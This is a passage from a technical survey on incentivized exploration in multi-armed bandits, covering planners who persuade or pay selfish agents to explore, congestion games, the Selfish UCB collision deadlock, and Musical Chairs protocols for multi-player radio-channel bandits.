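*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies agents who choose one after another between two options, each with a fixed but unknown reward. Agents see only a planner's recommendation and know the rule behind it. In the paper's example, option 1's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 5, with an average of 2. Option 2's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5, with an average of 0, so the first agent takes option 1.

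If everyone could see the result, the second agent would try option 2 only if option 1's payoff was below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise all agents would stay with option 1 forever. Averaged over all cases, each later agent would get about 0.35 less than the better option gives.

Now suppose the planner keeps the result secret and recommends option 2 to the second agent whenever option 1 paid less than 1. The agent who hears this knows only that option 1 paid between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. Option 2 also pays 0 on average, so the agent has no reason to refuse. (The model assumes that indifferent agents follow the advice.) This doubles the chance of exploration to one in three.

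For the third agent, unlike the second, a recommendation of option 2 may mean that an earlier agent tried it and found it better, in which case the third agent gains by following the advice. Because of that possible gain, the planner can also send the third agent to try option 2 for the first time when option 1's payoff was somewhat above 1. The condition that Kremer and colleagues derive puts the limit on that payoff at about 2.46. (They print 3.23, but their calculation leaves out the chance that the second agent found option 2 to be worse.) If many agents are still to come, the same reasoning raises the limit with each agent, and by the sixth agent the planner has had someone try option 2 whatever option 1's payoff was.

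In general, the number of agents who choose a worse option for the sake of the others does not grow with the size of the population, so the average loss per agent falls toward zero. The planner can do even better if agents don't know their place in line, because an agent who is equally likely to be anywhere in line wants what is best for the average agent, as the planner does.

Real rewards vary from one try to the next, so a planner needs many tries of each arm. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) describes a way to get them by hiding each explorer among other agents. The planner first recommends arm 1, which everyone initially prefers, until it has learned a good deal about that arm. It then divides the following agents into groups of L. In each group, it recommends arm 2 to one agent chosen at random, and recommends to the others whichever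 arm looks better given arm 1's results.

Suppose arm 1's mean reward is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, and the planner has found out which. Arm 2's expected mean is 0.5. Without advice, an agent expects 0.6 from arm 1 and takes it. With groups of ten, an agent told to take arm 2 can reason as follows.

1. If arm 1's mean is 0.3, all ten agents in the group get this advice.
2. If arm 1's mean is 0.9, only one in ten gets it.
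3. The advice therefore means that arm 1 is the poor kind with probability 10/11.
4. Arm 1's expected mean, given the advice, is about 0.35, so taking arm 2 is better.

The agent follows the advice out of self-interest, although one time in eleven it gives up 0.4 to inform others. Before hearing any recommendation, agents in this group expect an average reward of 0.68, compared with 0.6 without advice. The planner's knowledge of arm 1 can raise the agents' rewards, and the planner gives up part of that gain so that some agents explore.

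Mansour and colleagues prove that L must be at least

1 + (μ₁ − μ₂) / E[max(μ₂ − x, 0)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected means of the two arms at the start and x is the planner's later estimate of arm 1. (The group must also be large enough for the planner to learn what it needs.) In the example, this is 1 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. With groups of two, an agent told to take arm 2 is exactly indifferent.

The required group size rises steeply as agents become more confident about arm 1. If they think there is only a 1% chance that its mean is 0.3, the formula gives the planner one try of arm 2 per group of 198 agents. Once the planner has enough tries of each arm, it can run a more efficient algorithm. The full method's regret grows with T at about the same rate as UCB's, but it also includes a constant that depends on the agents' beliefs and can be extremely large.

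Sellke and Slivkins (2020) examine that constant in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*. They prove that selfish agents will follow ordinary Thompson sampling once the planner has enough results for each arm. Thompson sampling recommends an arm with the probability that it is the best, so its recommendation is evidence in the arm's favor. If all arms have the same expected mean at the start, agents follow it from the first round. Selfishness therefore causes losses only while the planner is collecting the initial results.

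To collect them quickly, Sellke and Slivkins have the planner use what it learns from each hidden try to give more valuable advice, which lets it hide more tries among later agents. The number of rounds typically grows only polynomially with the number of arms, but exponentially with the strength of the agents' beliefs. Their lower bound shows that no scheme can avoid the exponential growth. The example above suggests why. If beliefs about arm 1 follow a bell curve, the chance that it turns out worse than arm 2 shrinks exponentially as the curve narrows, and the planner can persuade agents to try arm 2 only because of that chance.

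Agents will not try some arms, whatever the planner advises. If agents are certain that arm 1's mean is above 0.5 and they expect arm 2's mean to be 0.5, nothing the planner could have learned about arm 1 would make arm 2 the better choice. When beliefs about the arms are independent, Sellke and Slivkins show that, apart from some degenerate cases, the planner can get agents to try an arm exactly when every other arm has some chance of having a mean below that arm's expected mean.

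These schemes also fail if agents can see the record of past outcomes, so a site that publishes every review cannot use them. In the example with groups of ten, an agent who could read the reviews and see that arm 1 averages 0.9 would ignore a recommendation of arm 2. The navigation service Waze, which Kremer and colleagues describe, comes closer to meeting the theory's conditions. Drivers cannot check what earlier drivers found, and Waze's co-founder has said that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road.

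The agents must trust the planner to follow its announced rule, and they must reason by Bayes' rule from beliefs that the planner knows. If the planner uses groups of ten because it thinks agents give arm 1 a 50% chance of being poor, but they actually give it 1%, they will still expect about 0.85 from arm 1 after hearing the advice and will reject the advice. One version of the method by Mansour and colleagues needs only rough knowledge of the beliefs and allows agents to differ somewhat. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) continues the effort to weaken such assumptions.

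### Showing each agent part of the record

A planner can rely less on the agents' reasoning by showing them real data instead of only giving advice. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), each agent sees the choices and rewards of some earlier agents and decides for itself. The planner fixes in advance which earlier agents each newcomer will see, so agents need not wonder whether the planner picked out flattering results and can take the average rewards at face value.

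The scheme relies on the fact that groups that learn separately rarely all make the same mistake (see the previous section). The planner starts with many independent focus groups, whose members see only their own group's history. Later agents see the combined records of several groups, which hold enough data on every arm to correct most early accidents. Immorlica and colleagues repeat this over several levels and overlap the records that different agents see, so regret grows with T at nearly the best possible rate. They first circulated the result in 2018, and the latest version is from March 2026.

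The guarantee needs enormous populations. Lobel, Mani and Reed calculate in *Asymptotically Efficient Distributed Experimentation* that the proof uses 2²⁰ · (log T)² groups, each containing many separate sequences of agents. For a million agents, that is far more groups than agents. Proofs of this kind often need much larger numbers than the method does in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover populations of ordinary size. Agents must also be unable to see the rest of the record. If they find all the reviews elsewhere, the focus groups merge into one greedy group, which risks lock-in.

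Lobel and colleagues propose a much simpler control, in which the planner only removes arms. Their agents choose repeatedly, see only their own results and always take the arm that looks best to them. The planner sees everyone's results and permanently removes an arm once the combined data show, with high confidence, that another arm is better. Agents stuck on the removed arm then have to try something else.

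They give the example of American doctors who prescribe experimental drugs under the Right To Try Act of 2018. A doctor has to choose what seems best for each patient and cannot experiment for the benefit of later ones. A regulator could not ethically pay doctors to experiment this way, but it can withdraw a drug that is not working.

This control needs enough agents that some are still using the best arm when the planner compares results. The chance that agents learning independently all abandon that arm shrinks exponentially with their number, so the number of agents needed grows with the logarithm of T. Lobel and colleagues prove that if the number of agents grows more slowly than that, regret is linear whatever the planner removes. If there are enough agents and no two arms have the same mean, regret grows only logarithmically. If many arms are equally good or nearly so, the planner cannot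 tell which to remove, and the number of agents needed also grows with the number of arms.

### Paying agents to explore

Payments work even when agents can see everything. A selfish agent will try a neglected arm if the payment covers the difference between the best-looking arm's average and the neglected arm's. In the earlier lock-in example, the worse arm had an average of about 0.5 and the better arm had failed on its only try, so a greedy agent would need a payment of 0.5 to try the better arm. If that arm then succeeds at its true rate of 0.6, its average reaches 0.5 after about six results and the payments can stop. But the planner does not know which neglected arm is the good one, so it also has to pay for tries of arms that really are worse.

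Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing Exploration*, worked out how much money is enough when rewards are discounted by a factor γ per round. Call the best total reward that a planner could get by choosing every arm itself OPT. With payments of at most b·OPT, a planner can guarantee a total reward of ρ·OPT on every problem if

√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ.

If the left side is smaller than the right, there is some problem on which the planner cannot reach this target. When γ is close to 1, guaranteeing three quarters of OPT requires payments of up to a quarter of OPT, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Guaranteeing 90% requires up to about 47%. With no payments, the guarantee falls to almost nothing, as one would expect from lock-in. These figures are for the hardest problems, and many others need far smaller payments.

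Agents with different tastes may need smaller payments to explore, because some of them will try unpopular arms anyway. Optimists explore without payment, as an earlier section showed. The next section covers a different payment scheme for agents who compete for the same arm.

Kremer and colleagues argue that, in their model, a planner who can both pay agents and withhold information should spend the whole budget on the second agent, because everyone who comes later can use what that agent learns. In their example, an agent who knows nothing about earlier results expects 2 from option 1 and 0 from option 2, so a single payment of 2 is enough to get option 2 tried. That is much less than losing 0.35 per agent forever. The saving is so large because one try reveals everything about an option, which is not true when rewards are random.

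Payments can also distort what the planner learns. Mansour and colleagues note that paying patients to join a medical trial may attract poorer patients in particular, and that discounts on a new service attract customers who care most about price. The results then describe those people rather than the wider population. Money compensates poorly for some losses, such as a bad outcome from a treatment the patient would not otherwise have chosen.

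## Selection conflicts: when agents on the same arm share or lose the reward

In the models so far, an arm's mean reward did not depend on how many agents chose it, so agents could choose the same arm without harming one another. With a radio channel, a parking space or a road, each extra user leaves less for the others. Agents competing for such resources can earn less as a group than they could, even if every agent knows exactly how good each arm is.

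Selection conflicts also change the benchmark for regret. If there are at least as many arms as agents, the group does best with one agent on each of the top arms. With means of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, two agents could earn a total of 1.4 per round, so they have regret even if both always choose the best arm.

### What agents on the same arm receive

Suppose several agents choose the same arm in the same round. In the harshest model, they all get nothing. This rule comes from radio, where two devices that transmit on one channel at the same time can destroy both messages. In a milder model, one agent, drawn at random, gets the whole reward and the others get nothing. In another, the agents split the reward equally.

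The one-winner and equal-split rules give each agent the same average reward, μ/n, but agents learn different things under each because only the winner sees a result under the one-winner rule. Boursier and Perchet also describe wireless systems in which several devices can use a channel at a reduced rate. An agent's mean reward then falls as the number of users rises, but by some formula other than μ/n, and there may be more agents than arms.

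An example with two agents and two arms shows how much the rule for agents on the same arm matters. Arm A has a mean reward of 0.9 and arm B has 0.3, and both agents know this.

| Choices | One winner or equal split | All lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both on A | 0.45 each | 0 each |
| Both on B | 0.15 each | 0 each |
| One on each arm | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.3 |

If agents on the same arm share its reward, each does better on A whatever the other does. If the other agent is on A, choosing A gives 0.45 and choosing B gives 0.3. If the other is on B, A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.15. Both therefore choose A, and the group earns 0.9 per round instead of the 1.2 it would earn if they chose different arms. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the total at the worst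 equilibrium, which here is 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33.

If B's mean is 0.5, an agent that shares A gets 0.45 and would do better alone on B. The agents therefore separate on their own and earn 1.4 in total. In general, two agents who share rewards separate if the worse arm's mean is more than half the better arm's. The price of anarchy is highest, at 1.5, when the worse arm's mean is exactly half and both agents stay on the better arm.

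Crowding also hurts the agents themselves. If they took turns on A in the 0.9 and 0.3 case, each would average 0.6 per round instead of 0.45. Agents who meet repeatedly could enforce this by each threatening to choose A in every round once the other has used it out of turn. An agent that breaks the agreement gains 0.15 at once and loses more later, so breaking it is not worthwhile if the agent values a reward in the next round at least a third as much as a reward now. But the agents first have to agree on whose turn it is, which is difficult if they cannot communicate.

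When agents on the same arm all lose the reward, each does better by switching to the other arm. Both ways of separating are equilibria, and both give the best total of 1.2, but nothing determines who gets A. If the agents are identical and each chooses at random, the only equilibrium is for each to choose A with probability 0.75, so that A and B give the same expected reward of 0.225. They then collide in 62.5% of rounds and earn 0.45 in total, half of what they would get by splitting A's reward.

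Agents who value the arms differently can avoid collisions but still settle on the wrong arms. Suppose agent 1 earns 0.05 on A and 0.95 on B, while agent 2 earns 0 on A and 0.05 on B. If agent 1 is on A and agent 2 is on B, neither will move, because moving causes a collision. They earn 0.1 in total, but would earn 0.95 if they swapped. Boursier and Perchet give an example of this kind in which the price of anarchy is unbounded.

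### Many agents, congestion games and the El Farol bar

With more agents who share rewards, an agent on arm k compares its present share with what it would get as a newcomer on another arm j. If n_k agents are on arm k and n_j on arm j, nobody wants to move when

μ_k / n_k ≥ μ_j / (n_j + 1)

for every occupied arm k and every other arm j. It follows that N agents spread out over the N best arms unaided only if the worst of these arms has a mean at least half that of the best. At the other extreme, all N stay on the best arm if even 1/N of its mean is at least as much as the second-best arm's mean.

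Most cases lie between all agents crowding onto one arm and each agent taking a different one. Suppose four agents choose among arms with mean rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, and agents on the same arm split its reward. Two settle on the first arm and one on each of the next two. Together they earn an average of 1.75 per round, compared with 1.95 if they used all four arms.

Economists call this a congestion game, in which the payoff from a resource depends on how many agents use it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that such games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. His proof uses a quantity that here equals the sum over all arms of μ_k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n_k). When an agent moves from arm k to arm j, this sum changes by μ_j/(n_j + 1) − μ_k/n_k, which is the agent's gain. Every move that benefits the agent therefore raises the sum. There are only finitely many ways to place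 the agents, so if they move one at a time, they eventually stop.

At such an equilibrium, agents who know the means earn more than half of the best possible total, however many agents there are. If the group's total reward is W, the worst-off of the N agents gets at most W/N. No empty arm can have a higher mean than that, or this agent would move there. At most N − 1 of the N best arms are empty, so filling them would add less than W, and the best total is less than 2W.

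Agents who move at the same time may never settle. In W. Brian Arthur's El Farol problem (1994), 100 people decide separately each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, and they enjoy the evening only if fewer than about 60 turn up. This is close to the rule in which everyone on a crowded arm loses, but with a capacity of about 60 instead of one.

In this problem, a forecast that everybody shares turns out wrong. If all 100 people expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. In Arthur's simulations, each person had several forecasting rules and used the one that had recently been most accurate. Attendance averaged about 60 but kept fluctuating. Some fluctuation is hard to avoid without coordination. Even if each person independently had a 60% chance of going, more than 60 would turn up in about 46% of weeks.

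### Rivals who learn the arms as they go

Li and Duan (2025), in *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, study N competing agents who choose among K > N arms. Each arm pays 1 or 0 with a fixed mean that the agents do not know, and any two means differ by more than some small amount η. If several agents choose the same arm, one of them, picked at random, gets the reward. The others see how many agents chose the arm but not what it paid.

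Agents cannot communicate. Each starts with a private guess at every arm's mean and, once it has a result from an arm, replaces that guess with the average of its own results from the arm. Each agent maximizes its own present and future rewards, discounted by a factor ρ per round, so an agent with ρ = 0 maximizes only its present reward.

An agent also has to predict how many rivals it will meet. Li and Duan assume that each agent believes all the others share its estimates and uses those estimates to work out an equilibrium. To support this assumption, they simulate five agents with random initial guesses and show that the agents' estimates of one arm, averaged over 100 runs, are close together. But estimates that agree on average can still differ widely within a single run.

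The selfish policy has a threshold form. Suppose an agent has been on arm k and expects a reward of r_k if it stays, which is its estimate of the arm's mean divided by the number of agents it expects there. An agent with ρ = 0 switches to arm j if it expects more than r_k there. A patient agent also values what it would learn, so it accepts less if it has fewer results from j than from k. The most it will give up is

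(c_k − c_j)(1 − r_k) / [(m_j + 1) · c_j · (c_k + 1)],

where c_k and c_j are its numbers of results from the two arms and m_j is the number of rivals it expects on j.

For example, an agent with 20 results from k and 4 from j expects a reward of 0.45 if it stays. If it expects no rivals on j, the formula gives 16 × 0.55 / (4 × 21), or about 0.10, so it may switch for an expected reward as low as 0.35. If it expects one rival there, the figure falls to 0.05, because it would share whatever it found. As results accumulate, the figure shrinks to zero and the agent becomes greedy. If it already has more results from j than from k, it switches only for an expected reward above r_k.

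The formula is approximate. Li and Duan derive it by assuming a simple plan in which the agent returns to k after a failure on j and stays on j after a success.

The benchmark for these agents is a planner who sees every result and chooses for everybody. The planner never puts two agents on one arm, because the second would add nothing there and could earn something elsewhere. It uses the same kind of threshold as the agents, but with pooled results and no rivals, and it considers only empty arms as alternatives.

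The two policies take different amounts of time to settle. By Hoeffding's inequality, (2/η²) ln(2KN/δ) results from each arm are enough for all N agents to rank the arms correctly with probability 1 − δ. An agent gets at most one result per round, so collecting them takes about K times that many rounds. The planner gets N results per round and needs only one correct ranking. The last column uses the constants from the proofs.

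| Policy | Order of the convergence time | 12 arms, 8 agents, η = δ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | (K/η²) ln(KN/δ) | About 18,000 rounds |
| Planner | (K/(Nη²)) ln(K/δ) | About 1,600 rounds |

The calculation for selfish agents leaves out the rounds they lose to conflicts, so the whole difference comes from the planner's pooled data. Li and Duan present the selfish time as a lower bound, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of results, which may be more than necessary. The proof also assumes that each selfish agent divides its choices evenly among the arms.

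### A loss without limit

Li and Duan's main result is that the selfish policy can lose almost the entire achievable reward. Suppose the agents care only about the present round, and each one's initial guess for arm 1 is more than N times its guess for any other arm. Even 1/N of arm 1 then looks better than another arm alone, so all N agents choose arm 1. If arm 1 pays almost every time, no result gives them a reason to leave. The group earns μ₁ per round forever, while a planner could earn the sum of the N highest means. With the arms numbered from best to worst, the ratio is

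1 + (μ₂ + … + μ_N) / μ₁.

If all these means are close to 1, the ratio is close to N, so it grows without limit as the number of agents increases.

This is consistent with the limit of 2 for agents who know the means. If those agents faced many arms that almost always pay, they would spread out, since a whole reward is better than half of one. The unlimited loss requires both rivalry and wrong beliefs. Wrong beliefs alone would do little harm here, because without rivalry every agent on arm 1 would earn nearly 1. With both, agents crowd onto one arm, share its reward, and never find out that the others are just as good.

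Li and Duan call this ratio the price of anarchy, but they define it more broadly than usual. They take the worst case over the agents' initial guesses as well as over the arms, and they assume the planner uses the N best arms from the first round.

In their simulations, the ratio depended heavily on the agents' patience. With 12 arms whose means were all above 0.9, initial guesses of 0.99 for the first arm and 0.05 for the rest, and ρ = 0.05, the ratio exceeded 10 for ten agents. The formula gives about 9.7, and chance may explain the difference because such a low ρ puts nearly all the weight on the first round. With ρ = 0.95 and other arms that mostly yielded about 0.24, the agents explored more and the ratio was about 2.

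### Why advice fails and payments can work

In the previous section, a planner persuaded agents to explore by controlling what they knew. This cannot solve a problem that remains when agents know everything. If both agents know that the means are 0.9 and 0.3, each earns more on A whatever the other does, so no recommendation for a single round will persuade either to switch.

When agents do not know the arms' mean rewards, a planner has to rely on their reports, and agents have a reason to lie if they will choose again, but not if they choose only once. Suppose an agent has found an arm that pays 0.8 on average and is alone on it. An honest report may attract a rival and cut the agent's average reward to 0.4, so the agent does better to report failures.

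Li and Duan state that no scheme based on information alone can make the worst-case ratio finite. Their proof assumes that messages do not change the guesses of the agents who strongly favor arm 1, and it does not involve lying. Sellke and Slivkins's planner, described in the previous section, could get agents to try an arm as long as they saw some chance that their favorite was worse. Li and Duan's agents have no such doubts because each guess is a single number, so the proof does not cover people whom good advice might convince.

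Li and Duan's solution combines recommendations with payments. In each round, the planner does the following.

1. It asks every agent for its estimates, its number of results from each arm, and the arm it intends to choose. It pools the reports and works out which N arms the group should use.
2. If an agent intends to choose an arm outside this set, the planner privately recommends an empty arm inside it. According to Li and Duan, the agent follows the advice out of self-interest, because the recommended arm also passes its own threshold for switching.
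3. If n agents want the same arm in the set, the one with the highest estimate of its mean stays and pays (n − 1)/n of that estimate. The planner pays each of the others to take an empty arm. The payment is the stayer's estimate divided by n, minus the mover's estimate for the new arm.
4. It observes what everyone chooses and imposes a large fine on any agent that leaves its assigned arm. The money compensates the agent it collided with.

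If A has a mean of 0.9 and B a mean of 0.3, the agent that stays on A earns 0.9 and pays 0.45, while the agent that moves to B earns 0.3 and receives 0.15. Both end up with 0.45, the same as if they had shared A. The group now earns 1.2 instead of 0.9, and the planner keeps the extra 0.3. The charge to the agent that stays always covers the payments to those that move, so the planner never needs outside money.

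If all agents follow the scheme, they always use the arms the planner would choose, the ratio falls to 1, and convergence takes as long as it does for the planner. In a simulation with 8 agents and 12 arms, the agents' average error in estimating the means fell below 0.02 within 250 rounds. With selfish agents, or with a planner that only withheld information, the error was still above 0.05 after 500 rounds.

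The scheme requires a planner that can see which arm each agent uses and can collect fines. It also requires honest reports, which the fine does not fully ensure. The fine punishes only agents that leave their assigned arm, so an agent can lie in its report and then obey. In the example, the agent that moves could report an estimate of 0.1 for B instead of 0.3 and receive 0.35 instead of 0.15, as long as the planner still ranked B second. This lie costs the planner money but leaves the group's total at 1.2. A larger lie could lead the planner to choose the wrong arms.

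### What a zero can mean

Conflicts also distort what agents learn. In Li and Duan's model, an agent that loses a contest knows it lost, so it doesn't lower its estimate of the arm, but it gets no result. If ten agents stay on one arm, they produce one result per round, and each sees only a tenth of the results on average. When agents split the reward equally, each gets a result, but an agent that doesn't know how many others chose the arm may misread it. An average reward of 0.45 could come from a mediocre arm or from a very good arm shared by two agents.

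The problem is worst when all agents on an arm lose. Besson and Kaufmann (2017), in *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited*, sort radio devices by what they can observe. Some listen before they transmit, so they learn whether a licensed user was on the channel even if their own message fails. The simplest devices, such as cheap wireless sensors, only find out whether a base station acknowledged the message, so a reward of zero may mean that the channel is bad or that they collided with another device on a good one.

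Suppose a rival uses an arm in half of all rounds. If the arm's mean is 0.9, the rival causes about 91% of the zeros that an agent sees there. If the mean is 0.1, the rival causes about 53%. An agent that knows neither the mean nor the rival's habits cannot tell how many of its zeros the rival caused. In the long run, the arm with a mean of 0.9 looks the same to the agent as an arm with a mean of 0.45 and no rival.

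An agent can learn from repeated tries that a rival permanently occupies an arm, but only if it knows roughly how good the arm is. For an arm with a mean reward of 0.9, six zeros in a row would happen by chance about once in a million times. For an arm with a mean of 0.01, the agent would need about 1,375 zeros in a row to be equally sure. If an arm never gives a reward of exactly zero on its own, a single zero always reveals a rival.

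### The Selfish algorithm

A simple response is to ignore conflicts. In the Selfish algorithm, each agent runs UCB on the rewards it receives, as if it were alone, and treats a zero from a conflict like any other zero. Unlike Li and Duan's strategic agents, these agents never consider what the others will do.

The algorithm can still spread agents out. If a rival is often on an arm, an agent's average reward there falls below the arm's true mean, roughly in proportion to the share of the agent's tries that end in a conflict. The agent then tends to move to another arm, without needing to know how many rivals there are.

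Besson and Kaufmann found that this often works well. With six agents and nine arms whose means ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, Selfish had clearly lower regret than the established algorithm RhoRand. In RhoRand, each agent draws a random rank, aims for the arm at that rank and redraws after a conflict. Unlike Selfish agents, RhoRand agents must know how many agents there are and observe the state of the channel.

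The idea also has some support from a trial on real equipment. Boursier and Perchet describe how Moy and Besson (2019) had a device on a wireless network in Rennes, France, use UCB to choose among three channels. Within 129 transmissions, it performed twice as well as devices that chose at random. But the trial tested only one learning device, and Selfish has trouble when several devices learn in the same way.

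In smaller problems, Besson and Kaufmann found that agents occasionally lost most of the reward. They simulated three arms with means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 rounds each. With two agents, regret was at least 5,000 in 17 runs, more than 70% of the best possible total reward of 7,000. With three agents, regret was that high in 11 runs. The other algorithms in the comparison never had regret above 100 with two agents.

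Average regret can hide such failures. In the two-agent case, the 17 bad runs raised the average by only about 85, and a smaller set of runs might have included none. Besson and Kaufmann found the problem by looking at the distribution of regret across runs.

### How two agents collide forever

The failure is easiest to follow with two agents and two arms, where arm A has a mean reward of 0.9 and arm B has a mean reward of 0.1.

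1. In round 1, the agents choose at random. With probability 1/2, they choose different arms.
2. In round 2, each agent tries the arm it has not tried yet, so they swap places without a conflict.
3. With probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, A pays 1 both times and B pays 0 both times. The two agents then have identical records.
4. In round 3, both agents compute the same scores and choose A. They collide and both get 0.
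5. Both records change in the same way, so the agents choose the same arm again in round 4, and in every later round unless a tie between the arms separates them.

Both agents keep switching arms together and earn nothing, although they could earn 1.0 per round between them. With the standard UCB bonus, A's score in round 4 is 1.68 and B's is 1.67, so both agents return to A. After that conflict, A's score drops to 1.37 while B's rises to 1.79, and both move to B.

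The chance of this start is 0.5 × 0.66, or about 0.33, including the tiny chance that B gives a reward both times and A does not. Besson and Kaufmann counted 325 failures in 1,000 simulated runs. They report this figure for the three-arm problem, but it fits the two-arm problem. In *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits Without Collision*, Trinh and Combes (2021) used a variant with a tighter confidence bound and the same two means, and almost 200 of their 500 runs failed.

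A third arm makes this start much less dangerous. After one try of each arm, every result is 0 or 1, so at least two of the three arms have the same record. When the agents choose between those two, they break the tie at random and may pick different arms. Besson and Kaufmann conjecture that the probability of failure generally shrinks as the numbers of arms and agents grow, which agrees with their simulations of 9 and 17 arms.

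### The proof of linear regret

The argument above leaves open whether the scores of two arms might tie by coincidence, which would give the agents a chance to separate. Boursier and Perchet (2018) proved in *SIC-MMAB* that such a tie cannot happen if rewards are 0 or 1 and the agents have a different number of successes on each arm. Those numbers stay fixed during the deadlock because every conflict gives a reward of 0.

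Suppose that in round t, one arm has s successes in n tries and another has s′ successes in n′ tries, with s different from s′. A tie means that

s/n + √(2 ln t / n) = s′/n′ + √(2 ln t / n′).

1. If n = n′, the bonuses are equal and the averages are not, so there is no tie.
2. If n and n′ differ, a tie requires the difference between the two bonuses to equal a difference between two fractions, which is a rational number.
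3. Squaring this equation, isolating the remaining square root and squaring again gives a quadratic equation for ln t. Its coefficients are all rational, and the coefficient of (ln t)² is not zero.
4. So ln t would have to be the solution of a polynomial equation with rational coefficients. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, the natural logarithm of a whole number above 1 is never such a solution. The scores therefore never tie.

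Once two agents have identical records of this kind, they collide in every later round. The probability that this happens does not depend on the length of the run, so expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. In the two-arm example, the agents lose 1.0 per round with probability 0.33, which adds about 330 units of expected regret per 1,000 rounds.

The proof assumes that the agents compute their scores with infinite precision. A computer rounds numbers, so it may treat two extremely close scores as equal, and a random tie-break could then separate the agents. Boursier and Perchet therefore describe the proof as only theoretical. They add that such ties did not appear in experiments, so if rounding does end the deadlock, it probably takes a very long time. Their later survey still lists the finite-precision case as unproved. The proof also covers only the standard UCB bonus,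 although the variant that Trinh and Combes tested fails in the same way.

The deadlock depends on the agents being exactly alike, so a little randomness can break it. Trinh and Combes have each agent add its own small random number, shrinking as 1/t, to each score. None of their 500 runs of the two-arm problem had regret above 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, whereas the failed runs of the original algorithm earned almost no reward.

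A rough calculation suggests why such small noise is enough. Agents in a deadlock keep switching between the arms, so the two scores stay very close. By round 1,000, the scores typically differ by about 0.0002, while the noise is about 0.001. This difference shrinks faster than the noise as the run goes on, so the agents still have a good chance of separating.

Trinh and Combes proved that the noise does no lasting harm to an agent that learns alone, but they could not prove a regret bound for several agents. In their simulations, the modified algorithm had lower regret than the leading alternatives in almost every setting, sometimes by a factor of 200. The exception was when all arms had the same mean, so the agents only needed to find separate arms. Algorithms that explicitly assign arms to agents did better in that case.

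Real devices may also avoid the deadlock by accident. Boursier and Perchet note that European rules allow devices in one widely used radio band to transmit only 1% of the time. Two such devices rarely transmit at the same moment, and when one transmits alone, it can get a reward that the other does not, so their records then differ.

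## Protocols that spread agents across arms

The deadlock in the previous section happens because each agent ignores the others. Agents that all follow a protocol designed to handle conflicts can do much better. Most of these protocols use the radio model, in which agents that choose the same arm all get nothing. Unless stated otherwise, N agents share K arms, K is at least N, and each arm has the same mean reward for every agent. The aim is to put one agent on each of the N best arms.

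The benchmark is a planner who sees every result and assigns every agent to an arm. The planner still has some regret because it has to learn which N arms are best. Suppose two agents share arms with means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The planner's difficulty is telling the 0.6 arm from the 0.5 arm. A 1987 extension of the Lai and Robbins bound implies that the planner's regret grows by about 11 units for each tenfold increase in rounds, the same as for a lone learner with only those two arms.

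### Ranks agreed in advance

Agents that start with distinct ranks do not need to search. If agent j always takes the arm it ranks j-th, agent 1 averages 0.9 in the example and agent 2 averages 0.6. The survey by Boursier and Perchet also describes a more equal arrangement, in which the agents rotate through the N best arms, each one step behind the next. Both agents in the example then average 0.75.

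Agents collide when they rank the arms differently. If agent 2 has received unusually low rewards from the best arm and ranks it second, it takes that arm and collides with agent 1. When the top two means are 0.90 and 0.89, the agents may disagree about the order for thousands of rounds. They can avoid this by rotating through their N best arms in a fixed order, such as by arm number, because they then have to agree only on which arms are in the set.

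In both methods, every agent has to gather its own evidence about every arm. Besson and Kaufmann proved that any protocol in which agents learn nothing from conflicts has at least N times the planner's regret in the long run. For the two agents in the example, that lower bound is about 23 units of regret per tenfold increase in rounds.

### Searching at random for a free arm

Agents without ranks can search for free arms at random. In random orthogonalisation, each agent picks an arm at random, keeps it until a conflict, then picks again. *Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) introduced Musical Chairs, in which an agent keeps the first arm where it finds itself alone, even if others later collide with it there.

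Suppose three agents search among three arms, each picking uniformly at random. In the first round, an agent is alone if neither of the others picks its arm, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9. All three are alone with probability 2/9, exactly one is alone with probability 2/3, and all three collide with probability 1/9.

With three agents and three arms, random orthogonalisation has a 2/9 chance of finishing in each round, so the search takes 4.5 rounds on average. An agent that already has an arm may lose it when a searcher arrives. Under Musical Chairs, an agent keeps its arm once it has one. When two agents are still searching, each has a 4/9 chance per round of being alone on a free arm. The last agent has a 1/3 chance per round of finding the last free arm. The search takes 3.75 rounds on average.

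To search only among the best arms, the agents need to know which arms those are and how many agents there are. Rosenski and colleagues have every agent choose uniformly at random for a fixed learning period. Each agent averages the rewards it received when it was alone and counts its conflicts. An agent avoids a conflict in a given round with probability (1 − 1/K)^(N−1), so it can solve for N:

N ≈ 1 + ln(share of rounds without a conflict) / ln(1 − 1/K).

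For example, an agent with ten arms that collides in 271 of 1,000 rounds avoids collisions in a fraction 0.729 of them. Since 0.729 is 0.9³, the agent concludes that there are four agents, including itself. All agents then play Musical Chairs on the four arms with the highest average rewards, and each stays on the arm where it settles.

The method requires agents to notice conflicts, start together and know a lower bound on the gap between the N-th best arm and the next. For ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, the formula of Rosenski and colleagues sets the learning period at about 170,000 rounds. The search that follows adds at most about 240 units of regret for four agents, and regret then stops growing. But if the agents learned the wrong arms or the wrong N, regret keeps growing in every later round. To keep expected regret low, the allowed chance of error has to shrink as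 the run length T increases, so the learning period grows with ln T.

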